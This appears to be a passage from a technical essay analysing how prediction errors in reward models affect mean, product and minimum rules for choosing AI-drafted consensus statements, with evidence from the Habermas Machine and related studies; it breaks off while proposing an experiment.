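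The square root increases the sample size needed. Suppose an analyst wants at most a 5 percent chance of seeing only zeros when the quantity being estimated is 0.02. If that quantity is p, 149 observations are enough. If it is √p, then p is 0.0004, and the analyst needs about 7,500. A different estimator would not help, because an all-zero sample looks the same whether p is zero or small.

Cousins's second example gives the two groups different weights. If the second group has weight w, Nash welfare is p^w, which for small w can be far from zero even when p is tiny, so no single sample size is enough for every w and p. The same problem arises in a consensus group. If four people fully approve of a statement and the fifth approves with probability p, the geometric mean is p^(1/5), which corresponds to w = 0.2. At p = 0.05 the true geometric mean is 0.55, but 20 observations of the fifth person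 still give an estimate of exactly zero 36 percent of the time. If the true geometric mean were 0.02, it would take nearly a billion observations to distinguish it from zero with the same 5 percent risk.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar difficulty in repeated decisions. In their setting, a system chooses among several actions in each of T rounds and observes only how much each person gained from the chosen action. Regret is the total welfare lost compared with always using the best strategy. Earlier work had shown that regret on the raw product can be limited to growing about as fast as √T. Zhang and colleagues prove that regret on the geometric mean, with n people, grows about as fast as T^((n−1)/n) in the worst case. Halving the average loss per round then takes about 2ⁿ times as many rounds, or 32 times as many for five people. It takes four times as many when regret grows as √T.

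Both results depend on how steep the geometric mean is near zero. If four people's approvals are 1 and the fifth's rises from 0 to 0.001, the product rises by 0.001, but its fifth root, the geometric mean, rises by 0.25. Both results are worst cases and have little bearing on statements that everyone accepts to a reasonable degree.

They also concern the size of the score or of the loss, which depends on the scale, unlike the frequency of wrong choices. Suppose the statement with a true product of 0.05 competes with one whose product is known to be 0.03. The worse statement wins whenever the sample contains only zeros, which is 36 percent of the time on either scale. Each time, the loss is 0.02 on the product and 0.05 on the fifth root.

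Exact zeros arise when the estimates come from counting yes-or-no answers. A reward model that outputs a continuous score will rarely return exactly zero unless the system changes negative scores to zero.

### Negative predictions and clipping

A predicted approval can be negative even though true approvals never are. When σ = 0.1 and the true approval is 0.05, the prediction is negative 31 percent of the time.

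One negative prediction makes the whole product negative and puts the statement last, but two make it positive again. Suppose three people approve of a statement at 0.9 and two at 0.05, so the true product is 0.0018. If the predictions for the two opponents are both −0.15 and the others are correct, the plug-in product is 0.016, nine times the true value. If those two predictions fall to −0.25, the product rises to 25 times the true value, so the score goes up as predicted approval goes down. With independent errors, both predictions are negative about one time in ten.

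The obvious repair is to clip, replacing every negative prediction with zero. Clipping stops the reversal but makes the predictions too high on average, because it removes the largest negative errors and leaves the positive ones alone. With σ = 0.1:

| True approval | Average clipped prediction |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.040 |
| 0.05 | 0.070 |
| 0.2 | 0.201 |

Clipping nearly doubles the average product for the statement with two opponents, but it barely affects a statement that everyone approves of at 0.2 or more. The upward bias therefore mainly favors statements that someone firmly rejects. Without clipping, the product is unbiased, but only because spurious positive scores from pairs of negative predictions offset the negative scores. Clipping also creates ties, since every statement with at least one clipped prediction scores exactly zero. A statement that one person rejects can then get the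 same score as one that four people reject.

### Errors that move together

For two people, the average plug-in product is u₁u₂ plus the covariance of the errors e₁ and e₂, so it is unbiased only if the errors are uncorrelated. If the errors tend to have the same sign, for instance because the reward model overrates fluent writing for every reader, the product is too high on average, even for a fixed statement. If they tend to have opposite signs, it is too low. In the earlier example, one prediction was always 0.5 and the other 0.7, so the product was always 0.35 instead of 0.36.

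The bias grows with the number of pairs. For five people with c = 0.2 and one error shared by all, the average product is 42 percent too high. Goodman's note also covers the variance of the product when the factors are dependent. That formula uses the joint averages of the errors and their squares, and he writes it out in full only for three factors.

Correlated errors also distort comparisons between statements. Each pair of people adds a relative bias of roughly the correlation times the product of their two relative errors, so pairs with low approvals add the most. Suppose the errors have a correlation of 0.5 and σ = 0.1. If three people approve of a statement at 0.8 and two at 0.2, its predicted product is on average about 35 percent too high. For a statement with the same true product but equal approvals, it is about 25 percent too high. Under these conditions, the product rule's score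 bias differs between statements and favours those with several dissenters.

### The product as the chance that everyone approves

If each approval is the probability that a person would accept the statement, the product looks like the probability that all of them would. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to a language model that should meet several criteria at once, such as being helpful and harmless. For each criterion, the method subtracts the reward of a reference response from the reward of the model's response and passes the difference through a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The result is the probability that a judge would prefer the model's response to the reference. The method then adds the logarithms of these probabilities, which is equivalent to multiplying the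 probabilities.

One of the paper's examples shows why the scale matters. One response has a 0.9 probability of being good on each of two criteria, and another has probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99. The sums of their raw rewards are equal because the 0.99 makes up for the 0.45. The products are 0.81 and 0.45, so the response that does well on both criteria scores much higher.

If the method were applied to people instead of criteria, each factor would be the probability that a person prefers the draft to a chosen reference statement. This would remove negative factors without clipping, but the choice of reference would affect the ranking. Because the sigmoid is nonlinear, unbiased reward estimates would not generally give unbiased probabilities, so the product would no longer be guaranteed to be unbiased.

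The reading also requires people's own judgements to be independent once the statement is fixed, which is a separate condition from independence of the model's prediction errors. Wang and colleagues point out that the individual probabilities do not determine the probability that all the judgements are favourable, and they add independence as an explicit assumption. Kittler and colleagues need a similar assumption to derive their product rule, and concede that it may be unrealistic in many situations.

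The independence assumption can make a large difference. If five people would each accept a statement with probability 0.9, the product is 0.59, but the true chance that all five accept could be anywhere from 0.5, if no two of them would ever refuse together, to 0.9, if they always accept or refuse together. For twenty people, the product is 0.12 and the possible range is 0 to 0.9. Members who have discussed the question, or who follow the same news, will often react alike, and the product then understates the chance of unanimity. Members of opposed camps may react in opposite ways, and the product can then overstate it. For example, if two people each accept half of the statements but never the same one, the product is 0.25 and the true chance that both accept is 0.

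The top of each range is the lowest individual probability, since the whole group can't accept more often than its most reluctant member. The chance of unanimous approval reaches this minimum when everyone's judgements are aligned as closely as the individual probabilities allow. On this reading, the product and the minimum estimate the same quantity under different assumptions about how people's judgements are related. A reward model that predicts each person separately gives no information about which assumption is closer to the truth.

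## Whether larger groups make the problem worse

Each additional participant adds another predicted approval per statement that may be wrong, and some biases do grow with the group. The plug-in minimum of an evenly approved statement falls further below the true minimum, and the winner's raw product becomes more inflated. These biases alone do not show that a system choosing for a large group selects mostly on error. The question matters because Bakker and colleagues suggest that important future uses may involve many thousands of people. They kept to groups of four or five partly because their model's prompt could hold only a handful of opinions.

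The correlation between plug-in scores and true scores across the candidate statements is a better measure of the problem than score bias, which can't settle the question because it need not affect which statement is chosen. The system ranks the statements correctly if the correlation is 1, and its choice depends only on error if the correlation is 0. If both scores are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.7 means that the chosen statement is, on average, 70 percent as far above the typical statement in true score as the best one is.

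### When only individual tastes differ

Suppose true approvals vary independently across people and statements, with standard deviation τ, and each prediction adds an independent error with standard deviation σ. Suppose also that no statement is better than another for people in general.

Under the mean rule, averaging over n people reduces the variance of the errors from σ² to σ²/n. But it also reduces the variance of the true scores from τ² to τ²/n. The correlation is therefore

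τ / √(τ² + σ²)

for every group size. With τ = σ = 0.1, it is 0.71 for one person, for five and for fifty. Errors do add up across participants, but so do the real differences between statements. The choice loss even falls, because the true averages of the statements move closer together. With 16 statements, it is 0.023 for five people and 0.007 for fifty.

The same holds for the product, as long as the predictions are positive. The variances of the logarithms of the predicted and true products, and their covariance, all grow in proportion to n, so n cancels out of the correlation. The variance of the raw product also grows, which affects the reported number but not the ranking.

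The minimum rule behaves differently because it uses only the lowest prediction. With the same τ and σ, its correlation is 0.55 for five people and 0.35 for fifty, and it keeps falling towards zero as the group grows.

### Finding the least satisfied person

The correlation falls as the group grows because the person with the lowest predicted approval is less often the person with the lowest true approval. The figures below are for τ = σ, and those for five or more people are approximate.

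| n | Person predicted lowest is truly lowest | Same, by guessing | Correlation of plug-in and true minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 50% | 0.64 |
| 5 | 54% | 20% | 0.55 |
| 10 | 43% | 10% | 0.48 |
| 50 | 27% | 2% | 0.35 |

For normal variables, the second column determines the last. Let ρ be the correlation between one person's predicted and true approval, and P(ρ) the chance that the same person is lowest on both. A slight increase in ρ raises the covariance of the two minimums only through cases where both belong to the same person, so the covariance grows with ρ at the rate P(ρ). The correlation of the minimums is therefore the area under P from 0 to ρ, divided by the area from 0 to 1.

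The limit of zero follows from a result in Sibuya's *Bivariate extreme statistics, I* (1960). When two normally distributed quantities are measured on each person in a group, the lowest value of one becomes independent of the lowest value of the other as the group grows, unless the two quantities are perfectly correlated. *Bivariate Extreme Statistics, II* explains the underlying condition as a growing lack of joint observations further out in the tails. With ρ = 0.71, 47 percent of the people in the lowest tenth by predicted approval are also in the lowest tenth by true approval. This overlap falls to 27 percent for the lowest hundredth and 16 percent for the lowest thousandth. The minimum of a larger group lies further into the tail, where the overlap is smaller.

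The limit is a poor guide to groups of ordinary size. *Nonparametric estimation of extremal dependence* (2014) notes that the function statisticians use to describe the limit cannot measure how much dependence remains at high but finite thresholds. The decline is slow as groups grow, and with fifty people the system still finds the right person far more often than guessing would.

More accurate predictions could offset the decline, but they would have to keep improving as the group grew. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, an essay on gwern.net, used simulation to find the ρ that gives an even chance that the same person is the extreme on both measures. It is about 0.66 for five people, 0.78 for ten and 0.89 for fifty. To keep an even chance, the prediction error would have to shrink from 1.13τ to 0.51τ as the group grew from five to fifty. Engelke, Kabluchko and Schlather (2012)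 describe Hüsler and Reiss's corresponding exception to Sibuya's result, in which the extremes stay dependent if the correlation approaches 1 fast enough as the sample grows. Bakker and colleagues' reward model predicts each member's approval from that member's opinion alone, so adding forty-five members to a group of five would not make its predictions for the original five more accurate.

However, naming the wrong person sometimes matters little. According to the gwern.net essay, a selection procedure should not be judged by how often it finds the exact extreme, since this counts a near miss as a complete failure. A better measure is the true approval of the person the system picks. *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics* (2020) restates David and Galambos's formula for the expected value of this approval. If the average approval is μ, and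 the lowest of n standard normal values averages −m, the person predicted to be lowest has an expected true approval of μ − ρτm. The next table uses μ = 0.6.

| | n = 5 | n = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest predicted approval | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| True approval of that person | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Lowest true approval in the group | 0.48 | 0.38 |

In the larger group, the person the system picks out as least approving is still well below the average, but their predicted approval is far lower than their true approval. Someone else's true approval is 0.07 lower than theirs, compared with 0.03 in the group of five. If the relation between plug-in and true minimums is roughly linear, the choice loss with 16 statements is about 0.05 at both group sizes, while under the mean rule it fell by two thirds from the smaller group to the larger.

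Sibuya's result also depends on the normal distribution. Suppose a few members reject a statement outright, with approvals many σ below everyone else's. Even if a hundred contented members joined the group, the lowest predicted approval would still belong to one of the rejecters, and it would hardly matter which one.

### When some statements are better for everyone

Drafts also differ in qualities that all members value, such as clarity or good sense. Bakker and colleagues acknowledge that their winning statements may be better written in general as well as tailored to the group. Unlike independent errors, these differences don't average out as the group grows.

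In the simplest case, everyone has the same approval of a given statement, and only this common quality differs between statements. The noise in the mean then falls from 0.45σ for five people to 0.14σ for fifty. The noise in the minimum falls only from 0.67σ to 0.46σ. It takes about seventy people to make the minimum as steady as the mean of five. To halve the noise it has at five people, the mean needs twenty people and the minimum well over a thousand. (The minimum's downward bias is the same for every statement here, so it doesn't affect the choice.)

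The next table gives the correlation between plug-in and true scores. Individual tastes and prediction errors each have a standard deviation of 0.1 when included, and common quality has a standard deviation of 0.05.

| What differs between statements | Rule | n = 5 | n = 10 | n = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes only | Mean | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| | Minimum | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Quality only | Mean | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
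| | Minimum | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Both | Mean | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| | Minimum | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

The product rule closely follows the mean when approvals are well above zero. Under both of these rules, adding people makes the choice more reliable if common quality matters at all. Under the minimum rule, a larger group averages away some noise about quality but makes the least satisfied person harder to identify. These two effects nearly cancel when statements differ both in quality and in how well they suit the least satisfied person. This balance depends on the numbers chosen, and with larger differences in quality, adding people would make the choice more reliable.

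### Splitting the error

So far every error has been independent of every other. A more realistic description splits the error for person i and statement j into three parts:

eᵢⱼ = bᵢ + sⱼ + rᵢⱼ

- bᵢ is a constant offset. The model puts all of person i's approvals too high or too low by the same amount.
- sⱼ is a shared error, which raises or lowers everyone's predicted approval of statement j.
- rᵢⱼ is the independent remainder, the only part in the calculations above.

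Offsets cancel under the mean rule, since they shift every statement's score equally. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (2026) gives a bound on the optimizer's curse in which this cancellation is visible. For M options whose errors average zero, the expected value of the largest error is at most

√((M − 1)/M) × √(V − M·E[Z̄²])

where V is the sum of the error variances and Z̄ is the average error across the options. An error common to all options adds the same amount to V and to M·E[Z̄²], so it drops out. If the options have no other error, the bound is zero.

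Under the product rule, an offset in a person's predicted approvals changes their influence on the choice. Suppose someone's true approval is 0.5 for one statement and 0.6 for another. Switching to the second multiplies the product by 1.2. If the model predicts both approvals 0.3 too low, they become 0.2 and 0.3, and the switch multiplies the product by 1.5. The person gains influence because the model underestimates their approval. This distortion applies to each person separately and doesn't grow with the group.

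Under the minimum rule, an offset can let one person's preferences largely determine which statement is chosen. Suppose true approvals vary with τ = 0.1 and the predictions are perfect, except that they underestimate one member's approval by 0.3. In a group of five, that member has the lowest prediction for about 95 percent of statements, so the rule mostly picks whichever statement they like best. In a group of fifty, they still have the lowest prediction for about 75 percent.

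If everyone has an offset and the offsets have a standard deviation of 0.1, the correlation between plug-in and true minimums is about 0.67 for five people and 0.38 for fifty. Under the mean rule, the correlation is exactly 1 for both group sizes. Drafting more statements doesn't help, because the same people's offsets distort all of them.

### Why training on pairs leaves the offset in place

The training formula explains why Bakker and colleagues' pairs of ratings don't determine the overall level of a person's scores. In its usual form, the model's probability that a person prefers statement A to statement B is

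1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the scores it gives the two statements for that person. Both scores depend on the same question and the same written opinion. Adding any quantity that depends only on the question and the opinion raises both scores equally, so the difference, the probability and the training loss all stay the same.

Adding a million more pairs would therefore not help determine the offsets. The level of each person's scores depends on the network's initial weights and the course of training. The original seven-point ratings contained information about levels, but converting them to pairs discarded it. A model trained to predict the ratings would have to learn each person's level, although people may use the rating scale differently.

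Another remedy is to replace approval with a quantity that has no offset. Cousins (2022), in *Uncertainty and the Social Planner's Problem*, analyses one such quantity, regret, which is how much worse an option is for someone than their favourite. Adding a constant to all of a person's approvals doesn't change their regret, because it shifts the favourite and the chosen option equally. Cousins shows that minimising average regret is equivalent to maximising average approval. However, minimising the largest regret is not equivalent to maximising the lowest approval.

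A member whose approval is 0.2 for every draft has no regret whichever draft wins, so they have no influence on a rule that minimises the largest regret. A member who approves of one draft at 1.0 and the rest at 0.7 could decide the outcome. Cousins warns that looking only at the largest regret may protect the status quo when one group is very happy with its favourite and resents any compromise. Regret is also about twice as hard to estimate by his bounds, because the value of the favourite is uncertain too. Removing the offset this way also removes the priority that the minimum rule gives to people who are badly off under every option.

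### Errors that everyone shares

No aggregation rule removes an error shared across all members' predicted approvals. If the model overrates a fluent draft by 0.1 for every reader, the mean and the minimum both rise by 0.1, whatever the group's size. The geometric mean rises by about 0.1, and by more when some approvals are low.

Shared errors can't be detected from the predictions alone. *Aggregating Correlated Estimations with (Almost) no Training* (2023) illustrates this with two estimators that both value one candidate at 10 and another at 15. Both estimators may be exactly right, or the candidates may be equally good and the estimators may share an error of 5. Likewise, if a reward model predicts that all fifty members would approve more of one draft, the agreement among its predictions is not evidence that the draft is better.

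Shared error is also the only case in which the claim about group size holds for the mean rule. Suppose a shared error with a standard deviation of 0.05 is added to the example where only tastes differ. As the group grows, the statements' true averages converge and the independent errors average out, but the shared error stays the same size. The correlation under the mean rule therefore falls from 0.55 for five people to 0.26 for fifty, and in the larger group the system mainly picks the statement that the model overrates most. With 16 statements, the choice loss still falls from 0.035 to 0.018, because their true averages are closer together.

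If statements differ only in common quality, with the same standard deviation of 0.05, larger groups help up to a limit. The correlation under the mean rule rises from 0.60 for five people to 0.69 for fifty, but it cannot exceed 0.71 without a better model.

### Members the model predicts less well

Prediction errors may also be larger for some members than for others, for instance because few people in the training data held views like theirs. Cousins studies a similar problem in which a planner estimates the welfare of several population groups from samples. He argues that marginalised and minority groups are often understudied, so the planner has less data on them and is more likely to overfit, that is, to choose an option because of chance features of the sample. A model can then seem fair in training but be systematically biased against those groups.

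The number of groups matters much less than the amount of data on each. Cousins bounds the average error in measures of overall harm, including the harm to the worst-off group. With g groups and m observations from each, the error is at most

r·ln(2eg)/(3m) + √(2v·ln(2eg)/m)

where r is the range of possible values and v, for the worst-off measure, is the largest variance in any group. Going from five groups to fifty raises the logarithm from 3.3 to 5.6. About 70 percent more observations per group would restore the same guarantee. The guarantee concerns the size of the score's error, so it doesn't contradict the falling correlation under the minimum rule.

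Sampling some groups more than others can be a better use of effort than sampling them all equally. In one of Cousins's examples, two groups have expected utilities of 1 and 10, and the planner cares about the lower one. Once the second group's estimate is accurate to within 9, further data on it are useless, and nearly all the effort should go to the first. But a group that seems well off can still matter if its estimate is imprecise. With estimates of 4 ± 1 and 9 ± 8, the minimum could be anywhere from 1 to 5, and only the second group could bring it below 3.

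Larger groups make this imbalance worse under the minimum rule. Suppose everyone approves of a statement equally, and prediction errors are twice as large for one member in five as for the others. In a group of five, that member has the lowest prediction 31 percent of the time. In a group of fifty with ten such members, one of the ten has the lowest prediction 76 percent of the time. To win, a draft needs predictions for these members that happen to be too high, so its score overstates how much they like it.

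The mean rule has a milder version of the same problem. In a group of five with 16 equally good drafts and σ = 0.1 for the better-predicted members, the winning draft's predicted approval is on average 0.25 too high for the poorly predicted member and 0.06 too high for each of the others. In a group of fifty, these figures fall to 0.08 and 0.02. The overstatement shrinks as the group grows, but it remains four times as large for the poorly predicted members.

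### Where the claim holds

The table shows whether error plays a larger part in the choice as the group grows.

| Error and differences between statements | Mean | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, only tastes differ | No, constant | No, constant | Yes |
| Independent errors, only quality differs | No, falls quickly | No, falls quickly | No, falls slowly |
| Independent errors, both differ | No, falls | No, falls | Nearly constant in the example |
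| Constant offset for each person | No, cancels | No, but changes people's influence | Yes |
| Shared error, only tastes differ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shared error, only quality differs | No, falls to a floor | No, falls to a floor | No, falls slowly to a floor |
| Larger errors for some members | No, falls | No, falls | Yes, their errors decide more often |

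## Evidence from systems that generate consensus statements

How much these effects matter in practice depends on the size and correlation of real predictors' errors. In the most direct test, Bakker and colleagues had people rate statements that the system chose under each of the three rules.

The same model drafted and scored the candidates throughout, and only the rule for combining the predicted approvals changed. The researchers used the members' actual ratings to compute the mean, the product and the minimum for each chosen statement. None of the rules produced the statements that scored highest on its own measure, although each was intended to.

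The researchers compared each pair of rules on each measure, nine comparisons in all, and counted how often one rule's statement beat the other's, excluding ties. In eight comparisons, the 95 percent interval included an even split. In the ninth, statements chosen by the mean rule had a higher minimum rating than statements chosen by the minimum rule, the opposite of the expected result.

One exception in nine is weak evidence of a real reversal. If the rules made no difference, the chance that at least one of nine such intervals would exclude an even split could be as high as 37 percent. The appendix gives no sample size for this experiment. Bakker and colleagues had 1,687 evaluation participants, and their other evaluations account for about 1,400 of them. If the remaining 290 or so took part in this comparison, they formed 60 to 70 groups and completed fewer than 300 rounds.

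### Why the rules came out alike

Bakker and colleagues suggest that the rules' outcomes are highly correlated, because even the mean rule raises the approval of the least satisfied members. Their main experiment supports this. On questions that divided the group, the mean rule produced a statement that every member at least somewhat agreed with in 40.8 percent of rounds, compared with 31.9 percent without selection among the drafts.

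The mean and minimum rules overlap a lot. If the approvals of five people vary independently, their mean and minimum have a correlation of 0.67 across statements, and differences in common quality raise it further. But the minimum rule can still do better. If individual tastes have a standard deviation of τ = 0.1 and the predictions are perfect, choosing among 16 drafts by the minimum raises the lowest approval by about 0.11 compared with a random draft, while choosing by the mean raises it by 0.08. A few dozen rounds with accurate ratings would be enough to detect this difference.

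Prediction noise can remove most of the difference between the two gains. With σ = τ, the gains fall to about 0.062 and 0.056, and detecting the difference would take roughly a thousand rounds. If σ is more than about one and a half times τ, the mean rule does better even for the least satisfied member, because the average of five noisy predictions then predicts the lowest approval better than the lowest prediction does.

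Person offsets have a similar effect because they cancel only under the mean rule. If offsets with a standard deviation of 0.1 are the only errors, the plug-in mean and the plug-in minimum both correlate at about 0.67 with the true minimum. With much larger offsets, the same member has the lowest prediction for every draft, and the correlation falls to 0.30 for the plug-in minimum but stays at 0.67 for the plug-in mean. Large offsets are plausible here because the reward model was trained on pairs.

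The win rates can't distinguish between these explanations, because overlap, noise and offsets would all lead to similar outcomes, and either noise or offsets could also produce the reversal. The predicted scores would be more informative. If the statements chosen by the mean and minimum rules had nearly the same predicted minimum, overlap would be the more likely explanation. Prediction error would be more likely if the minimum rule's choices had a much higher predicted minimum but no higher rated minimum. With an offset, one person's predictions would be off by a similar amount for every statement.

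### Noise in the ratings

The ratings used as the truth in this experiment are noisy too, so the lowest rating in a group is biased in the same way as the lowest prediction. Suppose each person's ratings on the seven-point scale vary by a standard deviation of half a point when they rate the same statement again. For a statement that all five members approve of equally, the lowest rating is then about 0.6 points too low on average. For a statement with a clear dissenter, it is almost right on average. A minimum rule that succeeded in finding evenly approved statements would therefore look worse than it is.

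Bakker and colleagues reduced this noise by removing inconsistent raters. Every participant rated each statement twice, and they measured the agreement between the two sets of ratings with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. They kept participants who scored at least 0.6, who made up 67 percent of those in the training data and 69 percent of those in the evaluation data.

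The filter can also make a group's measured minimum too high, because it removes the ratings of some members whose opinions the system used to choose the statement. If inconsistent raters are spread randomly across groups, only 16 percent of groups of five keep all their members, and the filter would remove the least satisfied member's rating in nearly a third of groups.

### How accurate the predictions are

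Researchers often report a reward model's pairwise accuracy, which is how often it picks the statement that a person preferred out of two. This can be converted into an error size. If ρ is the correlation between one person's predicted and true approvals, and both are normally distributed, the accuracy is

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

An accuracy of 75 percent corresponds to σ = τ, and 65 percent to σ ≈ 2τ. In the example with five people and 16 drafts, the minimum rule serves the least satisfied member better than the mean rule does only when accuracy exceeds about 69 percent.

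Bakker and colleagues' reward model was more accurate than six simple baselines, such as always choosing the longer statement or the one that shares the most words with the person's opinion. The second round of training used 57 percent more pairs of the same kind but raised accuracy by only about one percentage point.

The benefit of selecting among drafts gives a rough idea of the size of the prediction errors. In another experiment, statements from the 70-billion-parameter system beat those from a much smaller version 59.4 percent of the time. Bakker and colleagues report that selecting among 16 drafts had a similar advantage over not selecting. A perfect selector would beat an unselected draft well over 90 percent of the time. If scores are normally distributed, a win rate near 59 percent implies a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the predicted and rated means of drafts for the same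 group. The correlation is low partly because ratings are noisy, and perhaps also because people like one model's drafts on the same question about equally. Even if the correlation with true approval were twice as high, it would be well below the 0.55 or so that the minimum rule needs in the example.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) compared the Habermas Machine with human mediators and found that participants preferred the machine's statements 56 percent of the time. This result reflects the drafting as well as the predictions, but Tessler and colleagues report in their 2026 paper that the simulated election, which uses the reward model, contributed most to the statements' high endorsement.

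They also report that the reward model outperformed a large general-purpose language model not trained for this task. According to *habermas machine*, a forum post summarising the comparison, the larger model was Gemini 1.5 Pro, and it predicted people's rankings significantly worse than a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters. This suggests that training on people's actual preferences can matter more than size, though the result may not hold for current models because Gemini 1.5 Pro dates from 2024.

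Two measurements from 2025 also point to large errors. In one, Blair and Larson used data from 42 people who had each written an opinion on abortion and rated five statements. They prompted a language model with each person's opinion and checked whether it assigned higher probability to the statements the person had rated higher. The correlation rose as the prompt included more of the opinion, but they describe it as "still somewhat low" even with the full text.

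*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) built a separate reward model for each person from a dialogue. In a study based on the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about self-driving cars, these models predicted people's judgements with 65 percent accuracy, compared with 53 percent for a baseline. The study had only nine participants and did not involve group statements. The dialogue took 18 minutes on average, while Bakker and colleagues gave people five minutes to write an opinion.

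Even high pairwise accuracy would not show that a model is suitable for the minimum rule. A model could order every pair of statements correctly for each person and still be badly wrong about who is least satisfied, because pairwise accuracy does not detect a constant offset in a person's predicted approvals.

### Scoring the same statements with a second model

If a system selects a statement partly because its scoring model overrates it, the statement's advantage should shrink when a different model scores it. Part of the original score reflects qualities that both models detect, and the rest is specific to the first model. There is no reason to expect the second model to overrate the same statements, so its scores should show only the shared part of the advantage.

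Blair and Larson's experiments allow a test of this kind, although they replace approval with perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. Blair and Larson prompted the model with one member's opinion, computed the perplexity of the group statement, and repeated this for every member. A statement's score is its highest perplexity for any member, so lower is better. Like the minimum predicted approval, this score depends on a single member.

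Gemma 2 9B generated the statements for five questions, with three runs each. Gemma and a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored them. Best-of-N selects, from N drafts, the one whose highest perplexity for any group member is lowest. The prompted version of the Habermas Machine selects by predicted rankings instead.

| Candidates | Best-of-N, Gemma | Best-of-N, Llama | Habermas Machine, Gemma | Habermas Machine, Llama |
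|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.59 | 11.92 | 15.54 | 12.20 |
| 3 | 11.99 | 9.14 | 19.14 | 13.69 |
| 5 | 9.75 | 7.67 | 17.11 | 12.48 |
| 10 | 9.03 | 7.67 | 17.38 | 11.73 |
| 20 | 6.92 | 7.32 | 19.61 | 13.37 |
| 50 | 7.43 | 7.58 | 15.55 | 12.82 |

Increasing the number of best-of-N candidates from 1 to 50 lowered the score by 60 percent under Gemma and 36 percent under Llama. Most of the difference between the two models arose after the first five candidates. From 5 to 50, the score fell by 24 percent under Gemma but only 1 percent under Llama. The Habermas Machine, which does not select on perplexity, showed no clear trend under either model.

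Selection on error would produce this pattern, but so could other causes. Llama's scores for single drafts vary less relative to their average than Gemma's do, so a smaller gain under Llama may partly reflect a narrower scale. The averages are also uncertain. Under Gemma, 50 candidates did worse than 20. If the extra drafts come from the same source, that drop can only be chance. The Llama results for 5 and 10 candidates have the same mean and standard deviation but different ranges, so one entry may be a mistake.

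The order of the methods also changed between Gemma and Llama, which a difference in scale can't explain. Blair and Larson tested beam search, a form of their word-by-word method that keeps the partial texts with the best worst-member score. It beat best-of-10 under Gemma, 7.84 to 9.03 (lower is better), but lost to it under Llama, 10.16 to 7.67. Their lookahead search, which tries out short continuations before choosing each piece, showed the same reversal. Both methods use the scoring model at every step, so they have more chances to exploit its errors than a method that only compares finished drafts.

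Drawing many drafts looked better when a third model, GPT-4.1, ranked the statements from six methods on behalf of each member. Blair and Larson recorded the worst rank that any member gave, which improved from 5.33 for best-of-5 to 4.33 for best-of-10 and 3.33 for best-of-50. At least some of the gain beyond five drafts may therefore be real, even though it did not appear in Llama's results.

None of these scores measures human approval. A statement can be unsurprising given someone's opinion because it uses familiar phrases, even if the person disagrees with it. Gemma, Llama and GPT-4.1 may share errors, since they all infer a person's view from the same short text. Scoring with a second model reveals only the errors that the two models do not share, so the resulting loss of advantage may understate the full effect.

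Blair and Larson also ran one test with a group of 41 members, on how to improve a county in Kentucky. Best-of-4 scored 6.17, close to the 6.35 it averaged in their main experiment with small groups. But this was a single run on one question, with Llama both generating and scoring the statements, so it can't show whether selection on error grows with group size.

### Simulated groups that agree too much

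A language model's errors may also lean in one direction, for example towards too much agreement. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) compared 100 human groups with simulated versions of them. The groups had discussed the Wason task, in which people decide which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Shao created one AI agent for each participant, gave it that person's pre-discussion answer, and let the agents discuss the task.

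The simulated groups reached full consensus, meaning identical final answers, far more often than the human groups. About a fifth of the human participants never posted a message, which makes a direct comparison unfair. In the 45 groups where everyone spoke, the rate was 51.1 percent for people, 85.2 percent for agents in the model's chat mode and 95.6 percent for agents in its reasoning mode. The gaps were almost the same in a second comparison of 98 groups that used only the answers people had submitted.

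Agreement did not indicate accuracy. Shao replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with words so the model could not rely on the well-known solution. In reasoning mode, 98.7 percent of the groups still agreed, but 74 percent of all groups agreed on a wrong answer.

A reward model predicts each member's approval separately, so the closest comparison is a version of the experiment in which the agents could not see each other's messages. In that version, full consensus in chat mode fell to 31 percent, which suggests that most of the excess agreement in this mode came from the discussion. Full consensus in reasoning mode was still 91 percent, apparently because the agents dropped their assigned answers and solved the task themselves. This would be a form of shared error, in which the model's own view replaces the views of the people it represents.

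If a reward model had the same tendency, its predictions for different members would be too similar. Suppose four people approve of a statement at 0.9 and one at 0.2, and the model moves each prediction halfway towards the group's average of 0.76. The dissenter's predicted approval rises to 0.48. The minimum rule would then choose this statement over one that everyone approves of at 0.45, where the predictions would not change. Adding candidates or members would not correct this error.

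Shao's finding may not apply to consensus statements. The Wason task has a correct answer for the agents to converge on, while political questions usually have none. Shao also simulated a classroom discussion about the ethics of using AI in hiring, with 20 people in five groups. In that simulation, the agents changed their initial opinions less than the people did, which is the opposite error. The direction of the error may therefore depend on the task, though the sample is too small for firm conclusions. The main results also come from a single model in two modes, with a partial check on a second model. Shao adopted the comparisons that adjust for silent participants only after seeing the data.

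### An experiment that would measure the effect

None of these studies varies the number of candidate statements and the group size while comparing the winning statement's lowest predicted approval with the lowest approval that members then report. An experiment could do this.

1. Twenty people write their opinions on a question. The system drafts 16 statements and records a predicted approval for every person and draft, on the same scale that people will use for their ratings.
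2. Each rule picks a winner from all 16 drafts and another from a random four. It does this once for the whole group and once for a random subgroup of five, which gives at most 12 winners. The researchers add three drafts chosen at random.
3. All 20 people rate these statements twice, in random order and without knowing how the system chose them.

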